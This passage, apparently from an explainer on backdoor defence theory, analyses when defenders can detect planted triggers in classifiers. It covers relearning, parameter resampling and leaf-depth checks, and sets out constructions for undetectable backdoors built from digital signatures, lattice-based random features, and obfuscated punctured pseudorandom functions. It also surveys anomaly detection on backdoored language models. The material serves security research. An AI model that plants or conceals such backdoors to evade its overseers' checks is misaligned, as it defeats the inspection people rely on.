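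The defender's guarantees use the random trigger at the same point as before. A learner may produce a hypothesis that is wrong on a small share of inputs, and the definition of learning doesn't restrict which inputs these are. For example, the smallest rectangle around the medium-build examples is nearly always wrong at the edge of the true range, so an attacker who can choose the trigger will look for one there.

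Christiano and colleagues prove that the converse does not hold in a model of computation where all programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In that model, some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their example is a class of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs. With overwhelming probability over the table, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class. But under the uniform distribution, any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to submit, and a defender who accepts everything wins. In this case it makes no difference who picks the trigger. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which a short program can compute, could replace the random table.

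### Averaging over nearby functions

Relearning uses f' only to generate labels and then discards it. The alternative strategy keeps f' and examines the functions around it. Christiano and colleagues credit an earlier version of this strategy to Dmitry Vaintrob.

Define the distance |h − f| between two functions as the probability that they differ on an input from D. The defender starts with a prior distribution P over the class and gives each function h a weight of

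P(h) · exp(−m|h − f'|).

Functions close to f' keep most of their weight, and distant ones lose nearly all of it. The defender draws one function h with probability proportional to its weight (a Boltzmann distribution) and accepts if h(x') = f'(x'). A larger m concentrates the distribution around f'. Its role is similar to that of the sample size in relearning, since exp(−m|h − f'|) is roughly the probability that h and f' agree on m random inputs.

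Write Q_f for the distribution around f and Q_f* for the one around f*. The distribution should be narrow enough that a typical h resembles f, and wide enough that moving its centre from f to f* makes little difference. Since f and f* are at distance at most ε, moving the centre changes the distance to any h by at most ε. This changes each weight by a factor of at most exp(mε), and the sum of all weights by no more than the same factor. So for every h,

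Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε) · Q_f(h).

An event that is unlikely under Q_f is therefore unlikely under Q_f*. In particular, for every input x, the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) is at most exp(2mε) times as large when the defender draws h around f* as when they draw it around f. With m = 1/ε, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

This inequality holds for each input separately, so even if the attacker sees x* and designs f* around it, the defender loses at most the factor of 7.4. The defender must still bound the probability that a function drawn around f gets x* wrong, but that probability does not involve f*.

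The proof now averages over x*. If x* is drawn from D independently of f, the average probability that h(x*) differs from f(x*) equals the average distance between h and f, which is small by design. The trigger and f* may therefore depend on each other, but the trigger must be drawn independently of f. If the attacker picks x* with knowledge of f, the average distance does not bound the error at that input.

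For the indicator functions, let P and D be uniform, with N = 1,048,576 and ε = 2/N as before, and let m = 1/ε. Any two indicators are at distance 2/N, so each function other than f has a weight of 1/e relative to f. There are more than a million of these other functions, so the defender will almost certainly draw one of them. On a random input this does little harm, because h and f differ on only two inputs in about a million. Even after multiplying that fraction by 7.4, the failure rate is below 0.002 per cent. But if f = 1_a, f* = 1_b and the attacker chooses a as the trigger, the defender catches it only by drawing 1_a, which has a probability of about one in a million.

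For a class of VC dimension d and ε up to 1/(2d), this strategy reaches a confidence of

1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))).

The failure rate has an extra logarithmic factor compared with relearning. With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the bound is about seven times weaker, ignoring constants. Christiano and colleagues show that no choice of prior removes this factor as long as the proof uses the inequality above. The factor remains because the Boltzmann distribution always leaves some probability on functions other than f', much as a learner who knows that a constant fraction of the labels are wrong keeps some doubt however many examples arrive.

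Any prior gives this guarantee on average if f is drawn from that prior, but if an attacker picks the worst f, the defender needs a specially built prior. One way to build it is to draw m random inputs, choose uniformly among the labellings that the class allows on them, and take any function with the chosen labelling. With a less suitable prior, the defender can still estimate how reliable the strategy is on random triggers by measuring the average distance between f' and the functions around it, which is a good guide to the average distance around f. This estimate doesn't cover a chosen trigger, because a distribution can be accurate on average and still be wrong at x*.

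Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy more promising than relearning for real models. It needs only one draw from the distribution, and a defender could approximate that draw by adding random noise to the parameters of f', without training anything from scratch.

### Checking the depth of a leaf

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and moves left or right according to its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output, 0 or 1. The size of the tree is its number of leaves, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^(−k) of them reach a given leaf at depth k. That is one input in eight at depth 3 and fewer than one in a million at depth 20.

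A tree needs many questions to isolate a single input and change its answer without affecting others. The defender therefore runs the given tree on the given input and rejects if the input ends up in a deep leaf. For trees with at most s leaves and a failure rate of δ, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s. The guarantee requires uniform inputs and an ε below δ²/s².

Suppose s = 100 and δ = 0.1. Then ε must be below 0.000001, and δ/s is 0.001. Since 2^(−9) is about 0.002 and 2^(−10) is just under 0.001, the defender rejects from depth 10 onwards.

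When the coin lands heads, a false alarm can occur only if a random input reaches one of f's leaves at depth 10 or more. Each of these leaves receives at most 0.1 per cent of inputs, and there are at most 100 of them, so false alarms occur at most 10 per cent of the time.

On tails, the proof compares the leaf that x* reaches in f with the leaf that it reaches in f*. Any input that reaches both leaves gets one answer from f and the other from f*. Such inputs can therefore make up at most a share ε of the total. To reach both leaves, an input has to match x* on every bit that either tree reads along the way. If the depths are k and k*, that is at most k + k* bits, and so

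2^(−(k + k*)) ≤ ε.

With ε just under 0.000001, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 20, so at least one leaf has a depth of 10 or more. But the defender can see only the leaf in f*.

Because the trigger x* is random, it reaches a leaf of f at depth 9 or less with probability at least 90 per cent, by the same count as for false alarms. Whenever it does, k* is at least 11 and the defender rejects. The overall win rate is therefore at least 90 per cent.

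The check uses no labelled examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Relearning would also work for these trees, since efficient algorithms can learn them under uniform inputs by querying the function on inputs of their choice, and a defender who holds the function can answer those queries. But the number of queries these algorithms need generally grows at least linearly with the length of the input.

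Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like this one, it exploits how the given function computes its answer on the given input. This defence still needs the trigger to be random, even though it looks for signs of tampering in the computation, because an attacker who picks the trigger can defeat it by putting the deep leaf in f.

Suppose the attacker starts with an ordinary tree of eight leaves, all at depth 3. They replace one leaf that holds 0 with a chain of 17 further questions, which ends in a leaf at depth 20 that holds 1. All other exits from the chain hold 0. The resulting tree has 25 leaves and is the original function f. The trigger x* is an input that reaches the leaf at depth 20, and f* is the tree without the chain. The two functions differ on a fraction 2^(−20) of inputs, about 0.00000095, so f* is valid for an ε just under 0.000001. In f*, x* reaches a leaf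 at depth 3, so the defender sees nothing unusual and accepts.

The inequality for the two depths still holds, with k = 20 and k* = 3, but the claim that x* probably reaches a shallow leaf of f fails. On heads, the defender still accepts about 99.8 per cent of the time, because few random inputs go far enough down the chain to cause a false alarm. On tails, the defender always loses, so the overall win rate is slightly below 1/2.

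If the attacker chooses the trigger, no defender strategy wins more than half the time on decision trees with at most 100 leaves, whether it relearns the function, resamples it or reads every node of the tree. The indicator function of a 21-bit input can be written as a decision tree that checks the 21 bits one after another and has 22 leaves, so it belongs to this class. Any two different indicator functions disagree on 2 of the 2^21 inputs, again a 2^(−20) fraction, and the attack on indicator functions works unchanged.

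### Mechanistic defences for other functions

Leaf depth is a convenient measure because it directly gives the number of inputs that share a path through the tree. Other kinds of function have no such number. For a Boolean formula, which combines input bits through AND and OR gates, the natural counterpart would be to reject an input if some gate receives a combination of values that is rare on random inputs.

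Thomas Read found a formula that gets past this check. With four bits, let f be x4 AND x3, and let f* be

((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2 OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3.

Multiplying this out shows that f* equals f except on the input 1110. The same construction for n bits gives an f* that differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs. Yet for every n, each gate in f* receives every combination of values with probability at least 1/8 on a random input, so the trigger never gives any gate a rare combination.

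A random trigger does not remove this difficulty, because an attacker can move the exception to any input that ends in 10, a quarter of all triggers, by negating some of the first n − 2 bits in the formula. Multiplying out the formula does reveal the backdoor. The result contains x1 AND x2 AND ... AND x(n−1), which is true on the trigger 11...10 but on only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might therefore begin by rewriting the formula.

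It is not clear what the parts of a neural network's computation are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag cases where a model produces an output for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that current tools identify active features inside a network but not the mechanisms that act on them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors based on internal features. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

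Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a method that resembles Boltzmann resampling. They make many small random changes to a trained model's parameters and record how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes on different inputs. If an input relies on the same internal mechanisms as a set of trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The loss on a triggered input should move more independently because the input relies on separate mechanisms.

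On image classifiers with planted backdoors, the method scored 0.93 on average, on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. The best of seven established defences scored 0.83. These scores use the best threshold for raising an alarm, which a defender would have to find without knowing the triggers. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the method's score fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative. On language models, the method ranked triggered inputs as more anomalous than clean ones in at least 98 per cent of comparisons, even for a model whose training had disguised the trigger from detectors that read internal activations.

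The triggers in these experiments were not random. One was a fixed tag in the prompt, and another was a biography that identified the user as a software engineer. The method still caught the backdoors, but the attackers had not designed them to defeat it. Keenan and colleagues also tested only models to which someone had added unusual behaviour. In the decision-tree attack above, the attacker removes unusual behaviour, and the model the defender receives has no separate mechanism for the trigger to activate.

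## What do signature-based backdoors show about chosen triggers?

The attacks on indicator functions and decision trees each use one trigger, which the attacker chooses before handing over the function. The dishonest company in the bank example instead wants to turn any paying customer's application into a trigger, long after the bank has received the classifier, without letting the bank or the customers make triggers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that digital signatures allow this for any classifier. Their theorem is about testing a model without a suspicious input to examine, so it bears less directly on runtime detection.

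### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages so that everyone can check the signature and nobody else can forge it. It consists of three efficient algorithms. The first generates two keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. The second uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. The third takes the public key, a message and a supposed signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

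In the definition of security, the forger knows the public key and can request signatures on any messages they choose, as many as their running time allows. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that they were not given. "Negligible" means that, as the keys get longer, the chance falls below one over any polynomial in their length.

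Anyone with the public key can recognise a valid pair by running the third algorithm. Valid pairs must also be very rare among all strings, because otherwise a forger could find one by guessing at random. If each message has one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess is right with probability 2^(−256), or about one in 10^77. There are still many valid pairs, at least one for every possible message, but no efficient method finds a new one without the secret key.

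*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple backdoor that activates when the input contains a password stored in the model. Anyone who reads the model learns the password and can use the backdoor on any input. A model that checks signatures needs to store only the public key, which can be used to recognise triggers but not to make them.

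### What a tester with query access can find

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an ordinary input slightly in a way that changes the classifier's output.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers does more than negligibly better than chance at telling whether the model was trained normally or with a backdoor. It is *white-box undetectable* if the same holds for an efficient tester who has the model's complete description, including its weights.

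In the signature construction, the dishonest trainer starts with an honestly trained classifier f. The backdoored version f* checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, f* gives the answer the signer asked for. Otherwise it gives the same answer as f.

The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. No efficient tester with query access can find even one input on which f and f* differ.

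The classifiers f and f* can differ only on validly signed inputs, so they give identical answers unless one of the tester's queries carries a valid signature. Such a query would be a forgery, because the tester doesn't have the secret key. The tester's advantage over guessing is therefore no greater than their chance of forging a signature.

A tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers does no better than a bank that runs random spot checks.

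Reading the model doesn't help with the search either, since the forger in the security definition already has the public key. But reading it may well show that a backdoor exists, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verification procedure. Michael Kim, one of the four researchers, says in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the procedure could simply be a separate piece of code attached to the network.

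The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. This holds because the signatures can't be forged even by someone who can request signatures on other messages. The bank could collect thousands of signed applications, and a customer could buy a hundred, but neither could use them to sign another. This protects the company's business of selling signed applications.

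The theorem needs only some one-way function, because any one-way function can be turned into a secure signature scheme. It therefore does not depend on the security of any particular scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A backdoor built on a broken scheme would lose its guarantee, but the theorem would fail only if no one-way functions existed.

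### The separate result for random-feature models

The same 2022 paper contains a white-box result, which does not use signatures. ARC conflates this with the signature-based result when it says the white-box backdoor comes from a signature scheme. The two results rest on different assumptions and give different guarantees.

The white-box result concerns *random Fourier features*, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and changes only the random draw, taking the weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the honest one is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible even for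 quantum computers.

If no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of random weights apart, none can tell the finished networks apart either. Training is efficient, so a tester who could recognise the backdoored networks could also recognise the tampered weights by training a network on them and inspecting the result. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

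White-box undetectability is the stronger property, but the backdoor that has it works only with particular training methods, whereas the signature backdoor works with all of them. The white-box undetectable backdoor is also easy to copy, because its trigger is the original input plus a fixed secret vector. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both for networks whose trainers obfuscate them before release.

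Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that some planted backdoors are undetectable, up to a small statistical error, even to testers with unlimited computing power. They also note that, for the 2022 lattice-based backdoor, an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the planted ones, so the owner gains no special power from the planted pattern even though it stays hidden.

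### Signed triggers and random triggers

In the signature construction, the attacker fixes both f and f* first and the trigger comes last, whereas in the 2024 game the referee draws it between the two. The company takes a customer's application x and computes

x* = Activate(x, secret key),

where Activate is the second algorithm of the backdoor. It can do this for one customer or for a million, with the same f*.

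A referee could not take the company's place at this last step, because an input drawn from D would almost never have a valid signature. The attacker also cannot choose a D that produces signed inputs, because f* would then differ from f too often to be valid.

Under the actual rules, an attacker using signatures would first see a random x* and then need a public key under which x* is validly signed. The definition of a signature scheme does not guarantee that such a key exists.

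If the trigger is sampled at random from D, the total variation distance between the trigger distribution and D is 0. For a signature-based backdoor, the distance is close to 1, its maximum, because every trigger has a valid signature and almost no input from D does.

The guarantees for random triggers do not apply to signature-based backdoors. The proofs for relearning and for averaging over nearby functions bound only the average error over D, and signed inputs make up so little of D that the predictions could be wrong on all of them without violating the bound.

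Losing the guarantee does not mean that relearning would fail. Suppose f ignores the digits that signing changes, and so does every classifier the learner can produce. Then f gives the same answer on x* as on the unsigned application x, and so does each relearned classifier h:

f(x*) = f(x) and h(x*) = h(x).

If the customer is a random draw from D, the learner's error at x* is its error on a random input, and the usual bound applies again. The relearned classifiers would mostly refuse a bad loan that f* approves, and the vote would expose the signature. This derivation relies on two conditions that the game doesn't provide. The game lets the attacker choose an f that depends on every digit, and a real company's customers wouldn't be random draws, because either the company or the customers would do the choosing.

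### A defender who holds the trigger

The tester in the 2022 theorems is given a model and must find something wrong with it. Christiano and colleagues point out that both the signature result and the random-feature result belong to this setting. A runtime defender has an advantage over the tester because, when the coin lands tails, the suspicious input the defender sees is the trigger.

Suppose the bank can read the classifier and finds the verification procedure in it. The bank can then run the procedure on each incoming application and reject those with valid signatures. It needs only the public key to do this, even though that key doesn't help it forge signatures or find triggers. The check catches every signed trigger. A random application sets off a false alarm only if it happens to be validly signed, which has probability 2^(−256) in the earlier example. By the win-rate formula, the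 defender wins with probability 1 − 2^(−257).

Signatures alone therefore do not defeat white-box runtime detection. The defence is much like the one for random functions with a special input, except that the description here contains a test for a set of special inputs.

Even a defender who can't read the model gains from having the trigger. If they change one digit of the signature, it almost certainly stops being valid, since otherwise they would have forged a signature by chance. The classifier then returns f's answer, and a switch from approval to refusal would be suspicious if f usually gives such similar applications the same answer. Smoothing defences build on this idea, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can make the signature tolerate small changes.

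The table sets out what efficient testers and defenders can do in each case.

| Task | Signature backdoor, queries only | Signature backdoor, readable verifier | Random-feature backdoor, full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Infeasible | Easy, by finding the verifier | Infeasible |
| Make a new trigger without being given the key | Infeasible | Infeasible | Easy after seeing one input before and after the change |
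| Recognise a trigger when it arrives | Not covered by the theorem | Easy, by running the verifier | Not covered by the theorem |

The middle column holds only if the defender can find the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a shallow neural network can do the verification for some lattice-based schemes, so the verifier need not look like separate code. They don't prove that such a network would escape detection when inspected. Hiding the verifier reliably requires another tool, such as obfuscation.

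### Learnable classes and chosen triggers

By running the verifier, the defender can catch a signature that the given function accepts. An attacker who may choose the trigger can avoid this with the same swap that defeated the defender of the indicator functions. The original function accepts signatures under one key, the backdoored function accepts signatures under another, and the trigger carries a signature under the first key. On tails, the defender sees only the second public key, under which the trigger is not valid. If signatures under an unknown key look like random digits, which unforgeability alone does not guarantee, an efficient defender cannot detect the trigger.

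The signature-based result depends mostly on the swap, and the indicator functions are a better test of whether the 2024 theorems need a random trigger. Showing that the theorem about efficiently learnable classes fails for chosen triggers requires an efficiently learnable class on which the defender loses.

The indicators are such a class. A learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees an example labelled 1, then predict 1 on that input alone. Its error exceeds 1 per cent only if the special input has a probability above 1 per cent and has not appeared. After 299 examples, the chance of that is below 5 per cent, whatever the distribution. Yet the defender can only guess when the attacker chooses the trigger.

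Nobody has shown that a class containing signature verifiers is efficiently learnable. When signed inputs are rare, a learner can ignore them and still be accurate. But by definition, it must succeed under every distribution, including one in which half the inputs are valid pairs under some hidden key and half are almost valid. It would have to tell them apart from labelled examples, without the public key. So a defender's failure on such a class would not contradict the theorem, even if the theorem held for chosen triggers.

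Signatures show how much an attacker gains by choosing triggers with a key. An indicator function gives the company only a single, visible exception. With a signing key, the company can turn any customer's application into a trigger, while the bank cannot make one even if it knows the entire verification procedure.

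## Is a random trigger enough when the function can be obfuscated?

A defender who finds a signature verifier in the delivered function can run it on each incoming input. But an attacker may be able to scramble the function so that no efficient algorithm can find the verifier, or any other code that treats the trigger differently. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, every efficient defender can only guess against such an attacker. The attack follows all the rules of the game, including the random choice of trigger, and changes the function on only one input.

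A random trigger is therefore not enough to make defence feasible. This case doesn't show whether a random trigger is necessary, because an attacker who can choose the trigger can still draw it at random, so defence is infeasible either way. The evidence that the condition is necessary comes from classes like the indicator functions, where the defender wins only if the trigger is random.

### What the theorem rules out

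The theorem is about Boolean circuits, which compute an output bit from n input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. A class of circuits has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed polynomial in n. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

An efficient defender only has to succeed when ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. For large enough n, 2^(−n) is below any such threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1/n^10 and n is 100, ε must be below 10^(−20), and 2^(−100) is about 10^(−30). So if the defender fails at ε = 2^(−n), the class is not efficiently defendable, whichever polynomial is chosen.

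Christiano and colleagues prove that a random trigger is not enough if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Under those assumptions, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. Even at ε = 2^(−n), no polynomial-time defense strategy wins with probability ½ + 1/p(n), for any polynomial p.

The theorem needs some unproven assumption. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A learner could then quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, and with enough examples that circuit would probably be approximately correct. Polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable, and therefore efficiently defendable. Proving the theorem without assumptions would thus prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

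### Puncturing a pseudorandom function

One could make a truly random function on n-bit inputs by tossing a coin for each input and writing the results in a table with 2^n entries. A *pseudorandom function* replaces the table with a short secret key K and an efficient program that computes F_K(x) from K and x. It is secure if every efficient algorithm that can query the function on inputs of its choice has at most a negligible advantage in telling it from a truly random one. The definition in *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (2025) requires this to hold even for efficient quantum algorithms.

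The classic construction, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, uses a binary tree in which each node holds a random-looking string called a seed. The key K is the seed at the root, and a generator stretches each parent node's seed into two new seeds, one for each child. To evaluate the function on the input 101, the program goes right, left and right from the root, then outputs the first bit of the seed it reaches.

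This tree makes it easy to *puncture* the key, which means giving out enough information to compute the function on every input except one. To puncture K at 101, its owner gives out three seeds instead of K: the one for all inputs that start with 0, the one for those that start with 11, and the one for 100. These seeds are enough to compute the function on the other seven inputs. They don't help with 101, because computing its seed requires a seed further up the path, and the owner has kept all of those back. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 128 seeds.

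The punctured key Punc(K, x*) computes F_K correctly on every input other than x*. Even given this key and x*, no efficient algorithm can predict F_K(x*) better than it could predict a coin toss. The construction needs only a one-way function.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into one that behaves identically but is hard to understand. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same answer on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one the obfuscator started from. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) states the definition formally, including the size condition. An attacker can meet that condition by padding the smaller circuit with idle gates.

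With unlimited time, an obfuscator could go through all circuits in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the required function. It would then give the same output for any two equivalent circuits, so the output would reveal nothing about how either was written. An efficient obfuscator can't do this search, but an efficient reader must still be unable to tell from its output which of the two circuits it was given.

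Jain, Lin and Sahai built an efficient obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, and other researchers have since proposed candidates meant to withstand quantum computers. These obfuscators are all far too slow for practical use, but the theorem only requires that an efficient obfuscator exist. ARC suggests that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides where the puncture is, might be enough without an obfuscator.

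The obfuscation guarantee covers only circuits that give the same output on every input. Since f and f* must differ on the trigger, the attacker can't make the backdoor undetectable just by obfuscating both. The attacker also uses a punctured key to achieve this.

### The attack

1. The attacker makes D uniform, draws a random key K, and obfuscates the circuit for F_K. The result is the original function f.
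2. The referee draws the trigger x*.
3. The attacker punctures K at x* and writes a new circuit. On x*, it outputs a stored bit, the opposite of F_K(x*). On every other input, it uses the punctured key to compute the same answer as F_K. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

If the inputs have three bits, x* = 101, and F_K(101) = 1, then f* outputs 0 on 101 and agrees with f on the other seven inputs. In general, f and f* differ on exactly one of the 2^n inputs, so f* is valid for ε = 2^(−n).

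Without obfuscation, the defender could read x* in the description of f*, where the attacker has written it as a special case. The defender wins this way on the class of random functions with one special input, whose members have the same form as this circuit before obfuscation.

Obfuscation would also be useless if f were easy to predict. Suppose f refuses every loan and f* approves only x*. The defender can run f* on x*, see an approval, and reject, however well the attacker obfuscates f*. With a pseudorandom f, half of inputs get a 1 and half get a 0, in no discernible pattern, so neither answer looks suspicious.

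### Why no efficient defender can tell the cases apart

The defender receives f and a fresh random input x if the coin lands heads, and f* and x* if it lands tails. The proof connects these two pairs through two others, one of which contains the *restored circuit*. This circuit is the same as the one behind f* except that its stored bit is the correct value, F_K(x*). It is used only in the proof, and nobody in the game receives an obfuscated copy of it.

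| Pair | Answer on x* | Why no efficient algorithm can tell it from the pair above |
|---|---|---|
| f with a fresh input x | F_K(x*) | (this is heads) |
| f with x* | F_K(x*) | x and x* are both random draws, independent of f |
| Obfuscated restored circuit with x* | F_K(x*) | It computes the same function as f |
| f* with x* (this is tails) | The opposite of F_K(x*) | The punctured key doesn't reveal F_K(x*) |

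Replacing x by x* doesn't change the distribution of the pair, because the referee draws both inputs from D after the attacker has fixed f. Even a defender with unlimited time could not tell the two pairs apart. The proof that relearning works uses the same fact to show that a predictor which does well on ordinary inputs will probably also do well on the trigger. Here the fact helps the attacker, because a random trigger has no unusual features to hide.

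The next step replaces f with the obfuscated restored circuit. One of the underlying circuits uses the full key, and the other uses a punctured key and a stored bit. They agree on every input, including x*, so the obfuscator hides the difference once the attacker has padded them to the same size. The difference must stay hidden even though the defender also knows x*, and the formal definition allows for this side information.

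The last step flips the stored bit. Suppose some efficient algorithm answered "reject" 50 per cent of the time on the obfuscated restored circuit and 60 per cent of the time on f*. Someone who has only the punctured key, x* and an unknown bit could then store that bit in the circuit, obfuscate it, and run the algorithm on the result. If the bit is F_K(x*), the algorithm rejects 50 per cent of the time. If the bit is a coin toss, it matches F_K(x*) half the time, so the algorithm rejects 55 per cent of the time. This gap would distinguish F_K(x*) from a coin toss, which the security of puncturing rules out. The test runs the obfuscator, so it takes polynomial time only because the obfuscator does.

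The gaps from the separate steps add up. If α is the largest gap an efficient algorithm can achieve when the restored circuit replaces f, and β is the largest gap when the stored bit flips, the win-rate formula gives at most

½ + ½(α + β).

Both α and β are negligible. If each were 2^(−40), the defender would win, on average, less than one more game in a trillion than by tossing a coin.

### Enough information but too little time

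This result is consistent with the guarantee based on VC dimension, which puts no limit on the defender's time. A class of circuits that can each be described in at most R bits contains at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. For circuits with a billion-bit description and 128-bit inputs, the bound of 1 − 15dε means that a defender with unlimited time loses fewer than one game in 10^28.

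A defender with unlimited computing power could beat this particular attack, at least if different keys give very different functions. They would try every possible key until they found one whose function matches f' on a few hundred random inputs, then compute that function's answer on x' and reject if f' disagrees. A computer that tries 10^18 keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

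A defender who had the unpunctured key K could skip the search and compute F_K(x') in a single evaluation. The result always equals f'(x') on heads and always differs from it on tails, so this defender never loses. Christiano and colleagues and ARC both point out how easy the game becomes with this key. The punctured key doesn't help in this way, because it computes the function on all but one of its inputs.

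Relearning and voting fail against this attack because the function's answers are pseudorandom. A learner that could predict them on new inputs could also tell F_K from a random function. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, Valiant observed that such a family is hard to learn even if the inputs are uniform and the learner can choose its own queries. Obfuscation has little to do with this failure, because a learner uses only the function's answers on examples, and these are the same however the attacker writes the circuit. The attacker uses obfuscation against the remaining strategies, which read the circuit.

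Because the trigger is random, the attacker needs an f that is unpredictable on most inputs. Suppose f were an easily learnable loan rule on 99 per cent of applications and pseudorandom on the other 1 per cent, and the defender could tell the two groups apart. A random trigger would land in the learnable part 99 per cent of the time, where relearning catches it if ε is small enough. Even if the defender accepted everything in the pseudorandom part, they would win about 99.5 per cent of games. A fully pseudorandom f would defeat the defender completely, but it would be worthless to a bank because it would approve half of all applicants, seemingly at random.

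The attacker also has to write the circuits directly. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison training labels can't install a trigger check that is hard to learn. The model would have to learn the check from the poisoned data, so a defender who can see inside the model and has as many labelled examples of triggers as that data contains could learn it too.

For circuits, the random trigger still helps the defender, but only if the defender has unlimited time. The table compares circuits with the indicator functions, using uniform D and ε = 2/2^n in every case.

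| Class and trigger | Unlimited defender | Efficient defender |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator functions, random trigger | Nearly always wins | Nearly always wins |
| Indicator functions, chosen trigger | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Polynomial-size circuits, random trigger | Nearly always wins | Negligibly better than chance, under the two assumptions |
| Polynomial-size circuits, chosen trigger | No better than chance | No better than chance |

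The last row needs no cryptography, because every indicator function has a small circuit and the attacker can use the same swap as before. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution. It describes defence in the game of Christiano and colleagues as easier because the attacker can't choose the inputs, but harder because the attacker can choose the distribution. The 2024 paper also rules out a defence for some tasks, using different cryptographic tools.

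### Between learning and obfuscation

If the two assumptions hold, polynomial-size circuits are neither efficiently learnable nor efficiently defendable. The class of 2^n random functions read from a shared table is defendable but not learnable. Each n-bit key K defines one of these functions, which maps x to the table's entry at the concatenation of K and x.

Learning fails because the labels a learner has seen give no information about the rest. A learner that consults the table still has to find the right key among 2^n possibilities. Christiano and colleagues show that even learners that run for 1.5^n steps fail.

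Under the uniform distribution, the defender wins by accepting everything, and Christiano and colleagues extend this to other choices of D. A valid f* can only change the answer on inputs that each have probability at most ε. If these rare inputs make up at most 2δ of D, the referee seldom draws one as the trigger, and the defender loses at most a share δ of games. If they make up more than that, two random functions are very unlikely to agree on nearly all of them. For a given D, the probability that any two functions in the class are within ε of each other is less than

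exp((2n − 1) ln 2 − δ/ε − 2ε + 2).

With n = 128, δ = 1 per cent and ε = 1/100,000, this is below 10^(−356).

The calculation assumes D is fixed before anyone fills in the table, but an attacker could read the table first and choose a D under which two functions nearly always agree. This would not help much, because a random trigger would nearly always land where the two functions agree, making that f* invalid. To have a valid f* for many triggers, the attacker would need many functions that all nearly always agree with f under the same D. A similar counting argument shows that a random table almost certainly has no such group when ε is much smaller than δ/n.

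Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a defence is unsatisfying if it works because the attacker has no way to insert a backdoor. Their class of random functions with one special input avoids this problem, because the attacker can always insert a backdoor by moving the special input to x*. The class is still hard to learn. Apart from using a random table instead of a pseudorandom function, it differs from the undefendable circuits only in having readable descriptions.

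### Two open questions

The random table is too large for any real program to store. The conjecture is that a pseudorandom function could replace it, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The resulting class would certainly be hard to learn, which would prove half of the conjecture.

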